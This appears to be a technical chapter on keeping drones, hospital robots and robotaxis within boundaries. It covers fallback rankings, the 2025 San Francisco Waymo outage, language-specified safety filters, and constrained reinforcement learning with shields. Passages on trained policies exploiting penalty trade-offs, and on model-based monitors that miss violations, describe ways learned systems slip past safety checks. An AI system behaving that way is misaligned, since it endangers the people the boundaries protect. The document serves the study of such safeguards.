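NASA tested a system that replans in flight. Moore, Balachandran and colleagues, in *Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations*, describe 123 flights between June 2017 and March 2018, of which at most 55 involved keep-out regions. The planning software, ICAROUS, ran on its own processor and received warnings from Safeguard, NASA's independent boundary monitor. The team tested three responses:

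- After a first warning, the drone flew back the way it had come.
- After a second signal that a breach was imminent, it landed before reaching the region.
- In other flights, ICAROUS took over from the autopilot, steered around the region and then returned control.

In one flight, the team deliberately placed a waypoint outside the keep-in boundary. The drone turned back several times before ICAROUS rejected the waypoint and let the drone continue to the next one. If ICAROUS had not rejected it, the drone could have kept approaching the boundary and retreating until its battery ran low. Moore and colleagues saw no false alarms or missed detections from Safeguard, but they had not yet analysed the data in detail. A safety pilot stood by throughout, following the longest flights in a vehicle.

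Landing can break a boundary too. If its battery is nearly empty, the inspection drone might land in the lane the site keeps clear for fire engines. The drone is allowed to fly over that lane, so an ordinary keep-out region would be too strict. The operator needs to mark the lane as a place where the drone may pass but not stop. The hospital robot's map needs the same marking in front of lifts, fire doors and bedrooms.

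### Letting software choose the fallback

Several things can go wrong at once, and a remote pilot may not have time to sort them out. Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, tested NASA software that chooses a response from a fixed order of priority:

1. Land immediately if satellite navigation fails or less than 200 seconds of flying time remain.
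2. Fly to an assigned landing place if the pilot's radio link fails.
3. Hover if an obstacle is within 15 metres.

The software also estimates how likely the drone is to lose control and how many people a crash could hurt. Depending on the result, it does nothing, sends the drone to the assigned place or lands it at once. A separate monitor checks that the autopilot can carry out the chosen action. Hovering requires healthy navigation, for example, while an immediate landing is always allowed.

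In the first 61 flights, the software only recorded what it would have done. In the next 54, it commanded the autopilot. During one of these, the drone approached a virtual building and a virtual crowd at the same time, and the software correctly ranked the assigned landing above the hover. Later in the flight, it commanded an immediate landing while the drone was over a denser virtual crowd in a narrow gap between buildings. On a real street, that descent could have endangered the people the rule was meant to protect.

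In another flight, the software ordered an immediate landing because the battery was low. The pilot took over, hovered while a colleague confirmed the warning, and then flew back towards the launch point to land. The drone evidently had enough power for a better option than landing immediately. The flights are good evidence that software can apply a ranked list promptly, but they don't show that the ranking was right. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that virtual hazards did not allow full validation, and the autopilot offered only three responses.

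### A ranked list for the inspection drone

The safety module in *DesCert* gives highest priority to a low battery, followed by lost satellite positioning, a geofence breach, and a lost link to the ground station. This order suits the inspection drone, which can fly for a while without a link but not without power.

The battery thresholds depend on the way home. At 5 metres per second, the 162-metre detour takes 32 seconds, and descending from 40 metres at 1.5 metres per second takes another 27. With half as much again in reserve, the drone should turn back when about 90 seconds of flight remain. Landing on the spot needs 27 seconds, or 40 with the same reserve. The operator's list might then look like this, with the most urgent event at the top:

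| Event | First response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
| Drone not responding and close to leaving its operational volume | Terminate the flight | Call the emergency services |
| 40 seconds of flight left | Land on the nearest permitted ground | Report the location |
| 90 seconds of flight left | Return by the planned route | Divert to a nearer safe point |
| Satellite position lost for 3 seconds | Hold position using other sensors | Land |
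| Wind estimate of 7 metres per second | Fly to the nearest safe point | Land there |
| Radio link lost for 3 seconds | Fly to the nearest safe point and wait 5 seconds | Return home and land |

If two events occur together, the machine responds to the higher-ranked one. A drone waiting for its radio link to return therefore stops waiting when it has 90 seconds of battery left.

The link rule follows *DesCert*, which also counts interruptions. After the third interruption, the drone goes home even if the link has recovered, so an unreliable radio can't keep it shuttling back and forth. Other operators may prefer a different response, and PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lists options from doing nothing to flight termination.

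When a drone loses satellite positioning, NASA's software lands it immediately. The *DesCert* module makes it hover for 5 seconds and, if the signal doesn't return, fly back to the last waypoint using only motion sensors before landing. That may get the drone away from the pipes, but small measurement errors accumulate quickly. An error of 0.05 metres per second squared in measured acceleration causes a position error of ½ × 0.05 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds, which is 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute.

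The drone's 3-metre allowance for position error would last about 11 seconds. The drone would spend 8 of those seconds confirming the loss and hovering, which leaves almost no time to fly elsewhere. Without a camera or another way to determine its position, the inspection drone should land, and its operator should avoid routes that stay above pipes for long.

### A ranked list for the hospital robot

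The operator can start by ranking places for the robot to stop. The charging bay is best, followed by a marked waiting bay, then a stretch of corridor wall away from doors. The last choice is to stop on the spot, in which case staff should be able to release the robot's brakes and push it aside.

| Event | First response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner fails | Stop on the spot | Staff push the robot to a bay |
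| Position lost | Stop and look for known landmarks for 10 seconds | Call staff |
| Corridor too crowded | Wait by the wall for 30 seconds | Turn back to the last bay |
| Network lost for more than 5 seconds | Drive slowly to the nearest waiting bay | Stay there and display a phone number |
| Battery low | Go to the charging bay | Stop in a waiting bay and call staff |

Low battery is last on the robot's list of priorities, although it is near the top of the drone's. A robot that loses power doesn't fall, so it can deal with more urgent problems first, provided it doesn't run out of charge in front of a fire door. A robot that has lost its position has to stop, even in an awkward spot, because it might enter a bedroom if it kept moving.

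When the network fails, the robot has left its ODD but can still drive. If the waiting bays are 30 metres apart along its route, it is never more than 15 metres from one and can reach it within 50 seconds at 0.3 metres per second. Driving to a bay is safer for the ward than stopping in the middle of the corridor, as long as the robot doesn't have to pass through a crowd to get there.

### The San Francisco power outage

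On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, that 829 of its driverless taxis were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

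At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited for them at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5.55 p.m. and directed the cars to park or return to their depots.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself. The count also includes some stops caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that Waymo's cars needed manual retrieval at least 63 times. It also referred to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo counted stops rather than cars, and one car could stop several times.

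*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. An ambulance sent out at 5.14 p.m. came upon a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5.32 p.m., while firefighters were on their way to a fire near Grant Avenue, the city sent the first of two messages telling driverless-car companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocked one of the fire crews anyway, and a dispatcher was still on hold with the company at 5.53 p.m.

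Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Stopped cars also blocked public transport in seven reported incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

The backlog can't explain every case. Firefighters found a Waymo car in their way at the burning substation at 2.20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests. Waymo had told the regulator that its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in those first hours, which may be true but omits the incident at the substation. Waymo also knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four. SFMTA received 42 reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that the city's records were not designed to measure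 the effect of these cars, and that their effect is hard to separate from that of the outage.

### Safe for one machine, harmful for a fleet

Waiting for confirmation at a dark junction may be sensible for a single car, because the delay is short and the check may prevent a crash. But the outage gave hundreds of cars the same reason to request confirmation at about the same time.

Suppose ten assistants can each answer one request a minute. If four requests arrive each minute, cars seldom wait long. If 15 arrive, the queue grows by five every minute, so after 20 minutes 100 cars are waiting and the next car to ask for help will wait ten minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how many remote operators it has for its fleet.

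The stopped cars can then cause others to stop. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Even if the cars pull over in an orderly way, *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that a road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from a fleet.

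The outage also exposes a gap in the definitions. A car waiting for an answer has made only a temporary stop, so it may never start the fallback that would take it out of traffic. Smith argues that a system that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, may not qualify as one that can handle its own fallback. A time limit would help. After 30 seconds without an answer, for example, the car could look for a place to pull over, although it might still be unable to leave a blocked junction.

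Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a blackout area on the cars' maps so that the cars send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some human checks at junctions where the traffic lights have failed. The company hasn't published how often an assistant told a car not to proceed, so outsiders can't tell how much safety those checks provided.

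Both changes target power cuts, but other events can also stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Some ran out of power while idling and blocked the road (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

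San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and to have companies rehearse them with the city. A hospital with several robots needs a smaller version of this plan. If six robots lose the network together and all head for the nearest waiting bay, they may block the corridor outside it. They can't use the failed network to coordinate, so the hospital should assign each one a bay in advance.

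## Can a boundary stated in ordinary language be enforced?

In the examples so far, engineers and operators gave the machine its limits as coordinates and numbers. Someone who shares an office with a robot is more likely to say "don't go under the standing desk". In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) built a system that turns such sentences into limits for a small wheeled robot, and tested it with that instruction in a cluttered office.

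A standing desk is hard to represent on an ordinary obstacle map. The robot's laser scanner measures distances in a single horizontal plane, so it can detect the desk's legs but not the desktop above them. The map therefore showed the floor between the legs as free, and the robot's shortest route led across it.

### From a sentence to a forbidden region

A large language model, GPT-4o, first fills in a template with five fields. For the desk, the result might look like this:

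| Field | Meaning | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| type | Kind of constraint | Spatial exclusion |
| obj | Object it refers to | Standing desk |
| buffer | Distance to keep from the object | 0 metres |
| vel max | Maximum speed | None |
| angular vel max | Maximum turning rate | None |

The system handles three classes of constraint. Spatial exclusion keeps the robot out of an area, out from under an object or a set distance away from it. Kinematic modulation limits the robot's speed or turning rate, either everywhere or near a particular object. Abstract intent covers vague instructions such as "be quiet around the bed", which the language model has to convert into a distance, a speed limit or both, choosing the numbers itself.

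The software then has to find the desk. Roboticists call this step grounding, which means linking a word to a particular object or region the robot perceives. One image model marks the area that best matches the words "standing desk", but with rough edges. Another accurately outlines everything in view but doesn't match the outlines to the words. The system keeps the outlines that overlap enough with the marked area. It then uses a depth camera to build a three-dimensional model of the desk and projects it onto the floor map, which makes the floor under the desktop a keep-out region.

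### Scoring possible futures

A safety filter checks the robot's commands against that region. Engineers can't easily prepare a control barrier function for this job, because every new sentence may change the safe set. The filter simulates short sequences of commands instead and calculates a safety score:

*V* = max over command sequences [ min over time steps *l*(*x*) ]

Here *l*(*x*) is the robot's smallest margin in state *x* across all obstacles and active rules. For the desk, the margin is the distance to the forbidden region minus the buffer. The minimum gives the smallest margin along each simulated path, and the maximum selects the path where that smallest margin is largest.

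Suppose the robot is 0.6 metres from the region and the filter simulates three paths:

| Path | Margin at successive moments (m) | Worst margin (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Turn left | 0.6, 0.45, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Brake | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

The safety score of 0.5 comes from braking. The simpler version of the filter accepts a command from the route-following software if the predicted path keeps a margin of more than 0.25 metres, the robot's radius. Driving straight on fails that test, so the filter brakes. A second version tries 25 standard commands, rejects those that would use up the margin too quickly, and picks the remaining one closest to the original command. It slows the robot more smoothly but takes about 10 milliseconds instead of 2.

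Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not formally guarantee continued safety. The filter checks only a short way ahead and tries a random sample of 50 command sequences at a time, so it can miss a safe path or let the robot reach a state that has none. They argue that the danger is small in practice because their robot can stop within a few steps. But the inspection drone needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 10 metres per second, so a filter that checked only one second ahead could allow a command that made a breach unavoidable.

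### How well it worked

The team ran simulations in 12 indoor and outdoor scenes, with five runs for each instruction. One comparison system used the same kind of filter but only for physical obstacles. The other was an earlier language-based method with the team's filter added. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot followed the instruction throughout.

| Instruction | Runs | Feng and colleagues | Earlier language method | Obstacles only |
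|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an area or object | 20 | 100 | 70 | 25 |
| Don't go beneath something | 25 | 100 | 96 | 80 |
| Keep a set distance | 10 | 100 | Not supported | 0 |
| Move slowly near something | 30 | 93 | Not supported | 17 |
| Two rules combined | 15 | 93 | Not supported | 33 |
| Vague intent | 10 | 100 | Not supported | 0 |

For instructions like the one about the desk, the obstacle-only system complied in 80% of runs without being given the rule, so the new system could improve compliance by at most 20 percentage points. The new system also reached its goal more often. It did so while following the rule in 92% of runs, compared with 80% for the earlier language method and 52% for the obstacle-only system. With vague instructions, the new system never broke the rule but ran out of time in 40% of runs.

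The simulated robot had exact position data and noise-free sensors. Its route planner also received the forbidden regions, so the results don't show how well the filter would work with a planner that kept routing the robot toward the desk.

In the real office, the obstacle-only system tried to go under the desk. The earlier language method marked too large an area as forbidden and ran out of time. The new system went around the desk and reached its goal, despite drift in its position estimate and reflections from computer screens. The test covered only one instruction in one office, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it fails.

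### A rule with an "unless"

The hospital robot needs the rule "never enter a patient's room unless a nurse has admitted you", but none of the template's five fields can express the "unless" condition. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, can express the whole rule.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one sequence of events. It combines simple true-or-false statements with operators such as G ("always"), U ("until") and ¬ ("not"). Let *in* be true while the robot is in room 12, and *admit* be true while a nurse's permission for that room is valid. Three formulas look like reasonable translations:

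- ¬*in* U *admit*: the robot stays out until a nurse admits it, and a nurse must admit it at some point.
- ¬*in* W *admit*: the robot stays out until a nurse admits it, which may never happen. W stands for "weak until".
- G(*in* → *admit*): whenever the robot is in the room, it has valid permission.

The robot breaks the first formula if no nurse ever admits it, even if it stays in the corridor. Software that plans to satisfy that formula might even send the robot to look for a nurse. The second formula avoids this problem, but it stops restricting the robot after the first admission. If a nurse admits the robot for one delivery on Monday, it may return uninvited on Tuesday. The third formula forbids that visit, so it is closest to what the nurse meant.

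Even the third formula has a flaw. If permission expires while the robot is still unloading, the robot breaks the rule immediately, however quickly it leaves. The hospital could apply the permission rule only at the moment of entry and add a separate rule for leaving. LTL has no clock, but Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, show a way round this. Their simulated mine rover has to leave a blast zone within a set time, and an external timer makes a statement such as *deadline_60* true after 60 seconds. The hospital's rules could then be:

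G(*enter* → *admit*)

G(*expired* → (¬*deadline_30* U ¬*in*))

The second rule requires the robot to be out of the room before 30 seconds have passed since its permission expired.

AI models still make mistakes in such translations. Schön and colleagues tested two large cloud models and a small translator of their own, which can run on a robot without a network connection. They counted a formula as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended one:

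| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands with places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Sentences with unfamiliar, nested structures | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for the mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The small translator answers a series of preset questions instead of writing text, so its formulas are always grammatically valid. They can still have the wrong meaning, as its error rate shows. All three systems did best with the mine rover, which has a fixed vocabulary of 36 statements and 11 families of rules. The tests differ in other ways too, but this result suggests that a hospital should offer staff a limited set of rule types instead of accepting any sentence.

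### From meaning to movement

A robot can have the right formula for a safety rule and still make a plan that breaks the rule, or carry out a safe plan unsafely. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for these failures separately. Most of its rules concern household hazards, such as running a microwave with metal inside, but a keep-out rule likewise requires that a certain state never occur.

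SENTINEL first checks whether an AI model translates a safety rule into a formula equivalent to a reference formula. It then checks the model's high-level plan against the rules before anything moves. Finally, it simulates the model's actions several times, because the same prompt can produce different actions. It merges these runs into a tree and checks every branch with computation tree logic, which can express claims about all possible futures or at least one.

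An updated version of the study, with newer models, gives these results as percentages:

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe runs | Safe and successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 | 89.9 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 | 91.9 | 55.0 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1 | 91.2 | 26.9 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5 | 96.5 | 34.9 | 15.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 translated the most rules correctly and made the safest plans, but only about a third of its runs were safe. Some of the drop may be because the researchers tested plans in one simulator and movement in another with more detailed physics. They also found problems that don't show up in a plan. For example, a model may choose coordinates that put a lit candle too close to paper, and the software that moves the robot often has no safety check of its own.

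Zhan and colleagues also compared their logical checks with an AI judge, which correctly labelled 95% of safe runs but missed nearly 83% of unsafe ones. Letting the model try again with SENTINEL's examples of violations raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 points with the judge's feedback.

The checks cover only the runs that the researchers sampled, so they can miss an unsafe branch. Zhan and colleagues present SENTINEL as a way to detect violations, not to certify that a robot is safe.

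### Where a spoken rule can fail

Mistranslation is least dangerous when the software detects its own uncertainty. In Feng and colleagues' test of the language model alone, the model filled in the template correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other 8. This is a good result, but the test covered only 12 instructions. A confident mistranslation is harder to catch because the filter will enforce the wrong rule exactly. Before activating a rule, the system could guard against this by showing the nurse how it applies to a concrete case, such as whether the robot may come back tomorrow.

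A robot can apply a correct rule to the wrong object. In an office with three desks, the image model may pick an ordinary desk instead of the one the rule covers. Wang and colleagues give each object in their robot's map a stable label. If someone asks for "the red cup" and the map lists three cups, the AI model can retrieve stored pictures of each. If the pictures don't show which cup the person meant, the model can ask.

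It is also unclear what a robot should do when no object fits the description. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) told a simulated robot arm to grasp cubes of named colours when the scene contained only cylinders in those colours. In 64% of runs, the arm grasped the cylinders in the order the colours were named. That is helpful if the user used the wrong word, but not if they meant a different object. Tabbara and colleagues note that the right response depends on the user's intent.

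If the robot fails to detect the object at all, the filter has no forbidden region to enforce and reports an ample safety margin while the robot drives under the desk. The opposite error, marking too much of the scene as forbidden, can leave the robot with nowhere to go. In the simulations of instructions to avoid an area, the earlier language method timed out for this reason in 45% of runs. Bedrooms don't move, so a hospital can avoid both errors for them by marking them on the map during installation.

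Rules can also conflict. Software can detect some conflicts from the formulas alone, such as the one between "always stay in the corridor" and "visit room 12". Others depend on the building. In a narrow corridor, for example, the door margins would leave the robot no room to drive. Feng and colleagues instruct their language model to respond to conflicting instructions with a question, but it may not have been given the corridor's width.

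If the language model misses a conflict between rules and every simulated path breaks one, the filter uses the safety score to choose the path with the smallest breach. This is crude because it counts 10 centimetres inside a patient's room the same as 10 centimetres inside a wall, and even compares distances directly with excess speed. A hospital would need to rank the rules first.

People often don't say when a boundary expires, so expiry is easy to overlook. "Stay out of room 12" may mean until the doctor leaves, until the patient goes home, or permanently. Feng and colleagues' template has no field for an end time or for the person who gave the instruction, so old rules can accumulate, and nobody may know who can cancel them. The system also limits the number of active rules, so someone has to decide what happens when the list is full.

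### In the prompt or outside the model?

A designer can write a rule into the text that the robot's AI model reads, or enforce it in separate software that checks what the model tries to do.

Rules written as text are more flexible than rules enforced by separate software. In Wang and colleagues' system, Thea, house rules are text files that the model loads when a task calls for them. One file covers tidying a desk, including what to remove and what to keep. Staff can add a rule by editing a file, without new code or retraining. The model can apply the rule to objects that nobody listed, and it can plan a compliant route from the start instead of being blocked repeatedly. For a rule such as "be tactful when a family is visiting", there may be no sensor reading for separate software to check.

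However, the model may not follow the text. Tabbara and colleagues found that safety instructions in the prompt can have little effect on models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Wang and colleagues call their text files advice. To enforce any rule that must not depend on the model's compliance, they use fixed checks that run before or after an action, like the obstacle check described earlier.

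In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to a complete layer between the model and the robot. The model can only request an action. The layer checks whether the robot has permission and then allows, changes or refuses the request, or refers it to a person. It also monitors the action, manages recovery if something goes wrong, and keeps a log. As with run time assurance, the hospital could replace the AI model and keep the same checks.

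In simulation, Qin and colleagues' layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorized requests. Two simpler designs that only check requests in advance blocked the same share, but they detected no violations once an action had started. The layer detected 61.3% of those violations overall, with rates of 50.3% for entries into forbidden zones and 24.8% for cases in which a person came too close.

These detection rates are weak evidence of how well the monitor would work on a real robot. The simulation used a random draw to decide whether the monitor detected a violation, and the researchers set the average chance at 60%. When they raised that setting from 0 to 100%, the detection rate rose from 0 to 96.4%. The experiment does show that a check made only before an action can't catch a problem that begins during it.

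In one set of 1,000 trials, the layer checked every request but still allowed 17 of the 507 unauthorized ones. A check that can't be bypassed can still have incorrect rules, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the layer can be only as good as the policy people write for it. They also note that it suits models that request separate actions, such as "go to the lift". For a model that outputs continuous movement, the layer would have to limit speed and position directly, as a safety filter does.

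A check outside the model can also be unreliable if it relies on another learned model. Tabbara and colleagues trained a single filter to respond to different written constraints. The filter, which used camera images, reduced the share of runs with a forbidden collision from 76% to 46% in a grasping task and from 84% to 72% in a wiping task, but the robot also completed much less of its work. In a separate test, they asked 11 vision-language models to judge from images whether a robot had broken a stated constraint. The most accurate model overall recognized only 56.4% of the violations.

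Thea's evaluator, an AI model that checks whether an action has succeeded, did better, with 93.3% accuracy on 90 test cases. All its errors were false reports of success. If the hospital relied on it to confirm that the robot had left a bedroom, these errors would be worse than false reports of failure, because the robot could still be inside.

The hospital can use both methods for the same rule. The AI model can use the written rule that bedrooms are off limits to plan deliveries around them, and a fixed map and safety filter can stop the robot when the model gets it wrong. Spoken instructions could tighten the limits at once, because if the robot wrongly hears "stay out of room 12," the only result is a late delivery. Lifting a restriction should require something the software can check reliably, such as a nurse's badge at the door, because wrongly hearing "you may go into room 12" could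 expose a patient.

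## Can a robot learn to respect boundaries?

A safety filter corrects a robot that is about to cross a boundary, but training might produce a robot that seldom tries to cross it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for the results. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that selects its next action, to collect more reward. The obvious way to teach it a boundary is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every crossing.

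Suppose the hospital robot loses 1 point for each second a delivery takes and 60 points for entering a forbidden bedroom. The bedroom has doors onto two corridors, and cutting through it usually saves only 20 seconds, so the robot scores best by going round. Then a parked bed blocks the usual corridor, and the only other way round takes 90 seconds longer than cutting through. Entering the bedroom now loses the robot 60 points but saves it 90, so a well-trained robot goes in.

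A penalty of 600 points would prevent that, but it can still be too small when a breach is possible but not certain. If taking a corner at full speed saves 5 seconds and swings the robot over a bedroom threshold once in 200 turns, the expected penalty is 3 points per turn, and the robot still gains 2 points on average.

The designer also can't just set an enormous penalty, because a robot that breaks rules constantly at the start of training may then score best by hardly moving. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot arms to work around obstacles, shows how sensitive training can be to this choice. In one simulated task, raising the initial weight on safety from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the share of runs that finished the job without a collision from 58% to 26%.

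### A limit on the average

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and the breaches in separate accounts. The idea is old, and Eitan Altman's standard book on it dates from 1999. If *R* is the total reward in one run and *C* is the total cost of the breaches, the task is to

maximize E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*

where E is the average over many runs and *d* is the limit. Formal versions usually give later steps slightly less weight.

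Most programs solve this with the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty but lets the training software adjust its size. The policy maximizes E[*R*] − *λ*(E[*C*] − *d*), and after each round of training the software updates the multiplier *λ*:

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *β*(E[*C*] − *d*))

Here *β* sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the hospital allows one forbidden entry per 100 deliveries, so *d* = 0.01, and *λ* starts at 500 points with *β* = 5,000. If the robot enters bedrooms on 3% of its practice deliveries, *λ* rises by 100 to 600. If a later policy enters on only 0.4%, *λ* falls by 30. The designer states how many breaches are acceptable instead of having to guess the right penalty. Constrained policy optimization, an algorithm from 2017, aims for the same kind of limit by restricting each change to the policy.

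But a limit on the average doesn't restrict any particular delivery. At 300 deliveries a day, *d* = 0.01 permits an average of three forbidden entries daily. The policy scores best by making those entries where they save the most time, so all three might affect the same patient. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) makes the general objection that such limits leave "occasional but critical violations".

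Setting *d* to zero would solve this in theory, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if there are no breaches. In training, however, the multiplier could then never fall, because the measured cost is never below the limit. Even 300 practice deliveries without a breach wouldn't prove that the true average is zero, since a true breach rate of 1% would still be plausible.

### Why the best policy runs close to the line

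If a policy has used only half its allowance for entering bedrooms, and entering one more would save time, it can still improve. The best policy therefore uses the whole allowance, unless the fastest way to do the task needs less.

The shortest path round a corner touches the corner, so a robot penalized in training for every second it takes will learn to pass as close to a forbidden doorway as the rule allows. This is harmless in a simulator with exact positions, but a real robot needs a margin for position error. Designers can build that margin into the training, for example by starting the penalty for entry 30 centimetres outside the door.

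Real training runs stop before they reach a perfect optimum, and some finish below the limit they were set. *SafeDojo* limited predicted contact with obstacles to 0.2, and the prediction averaged 0.101 at the chosen stopping point. *SafeDojo* warns that this does not establish that the robot meets the original safety limit in use, because training controlled only the prediction.

### Blocking forbidden actions during training

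Before each step, a shield checks which actions are safe in the current state and lets the learning program choose only among those. Under the definition in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program takes only actions that the shield allows, and the shield leaves an allowed choice unchanged. A shield is much like a safety filter that operates while the robot is still learning.

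Shields can also limit risk. In a small grid world with slippery ground beside lava, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of ending up in the lava for every action in every position. The shield then blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold, set to 0.01 or 0.001 in the tests. The minimum distance from the lava depends on that threshold.

Like a safety filter, a shield depends on an accurate model. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out that an inaccurate shield may discard actions that are both safe and the best available.

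If the shield is removed after training, the robot's behavior depends on what it learned while the shield was there. Designers might want to remove it, especially if they have no reliable model of the real building for the shield to calculate with. Suppose the shield always blocked the action "turn into room 12" during training. The program never tried that action or saw a bad result from it, so its estimate of the action's value comes from its starting values or from similar doors that it was allowed to use. If those doors led to quick deliveries, the estimate may be high, and the robot may turn into room 12 once the shield is gone.

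A shield that corrects actions after the program has chosen them can even teach the program to make unsafe choices. For example, the program may choose to enter the bedroom, and the shield may substitute "drive on". If the program credits the good result to its original choice, it learns to keep choosing the bedroom. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the method, recognized this problem. The designer can instead punish the program for each corrected choice, but that doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so the paper concludes that the shield has to stay on after training.

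Later experiments are a little more encouraging. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) switched the shield off after 1,000 practice runs, either at once or gradually. The programs continued to earn more reward than ones that had never had a shield, and they earned the most after a gradual removal. But only the programs with an active shield never broke the safety rule. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also says that a safety guarantee requires keeping the shield on in the field. So a shield is a good way to avoid damage during training and often speeds training up, but a hospital should not expect a robot to keep obeying the safety rule reliably once the shield is removed.

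### SafeVLA

Much recent work applies constrained training to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The best-known example, *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), took a model that had learned by imitation and trained it further in simulated homes drawn from a collection of 150,000 indoor scenes. The robot received one penalty point each time it got stuck in a corner, hit something it had seen earlier but no longer had in view, damaged a fragile item, dislodged a precarious object or touched dangerous equipment.

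The table compares the result with a model trained only for its tasks and with one that had a fixed penalty. Success is the share of runs in which the robot completed the task, with or without violations, and cost is the average number of violations per run.

| Training | Find an object: success, cost | Pick up an object: success, cost | Find and fetch: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 82.2%, 12.36 | 91.2%, 7.08 | 60.5%, 43.36 |
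| Fixed penalty | 75.0%, 4.76 | 91.8%, 7.50 | 45.0%, 18.19 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.85 | 92.8%, 0.37 | 63.7%, 8.08 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA committed 84% fewer safety violations than the task-only model and completed slightly more tasks. The fixed penalty did not improve safety in the pick-up task and made the robot much worse at fetching. SafeVLA also eliminated the worst runs, those with more than ten violations. Even when failing at practically impossible tasks, it averaged 2.2 violations per run, compared with about 72 for the task-only model.

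These are large improvements, but the training limit was generous. Zhang and colleagues set it at 20% of the task-only model's violations, or about 2.3 per run for finding an object. SafeVLA stayed within that limit in the standard test, but averaged between 2.5 and 3.2 violations when the team changed the colours, lighting or materials in the scenes.

Tayal and Nambi later ran SafeVLA on a similar navigation task and counted a run as successful only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. The robot averaged 1.82 violations per run, almost the same as in the earlier test, but its success rate was 59%. If the two tests are comparable, then in roughly a quarter of all runs the robot reached its goal but broke a rule on the way.

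The robot also has to encounter hazards during training to learn to avoid them. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method to train a model in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its safety penalty was 5.01 instead of 1.85. A hospital would therefore need a simulator with many forbidden bedrooms, where entering them would help the robot finish its task.

Most of SafeVLA's gain came from fewer collisions. The rule most like a keep-out region is the one about dangerous equipment, which SafeVLA violated 0.065 times per run, compared with 0.020 for the task-only model. Both numbers are small and the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that SafeVLA's training reduced these violations.

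### Its successors

Tayal and Nambi's ShieldVLA replaces the limit on the average with a second network, the critic, which estimates whether the robot can still stay safe given its current state. This estimate is much like the safety score that Feng and colleagues calculate for spoken rules. When the critic estimates that the robot can stay safe, training rewards only progress on the task. Otherwise, it rewards only getting back to safety. As long as the critic is right, the robot can't make up for a breach by saving time.

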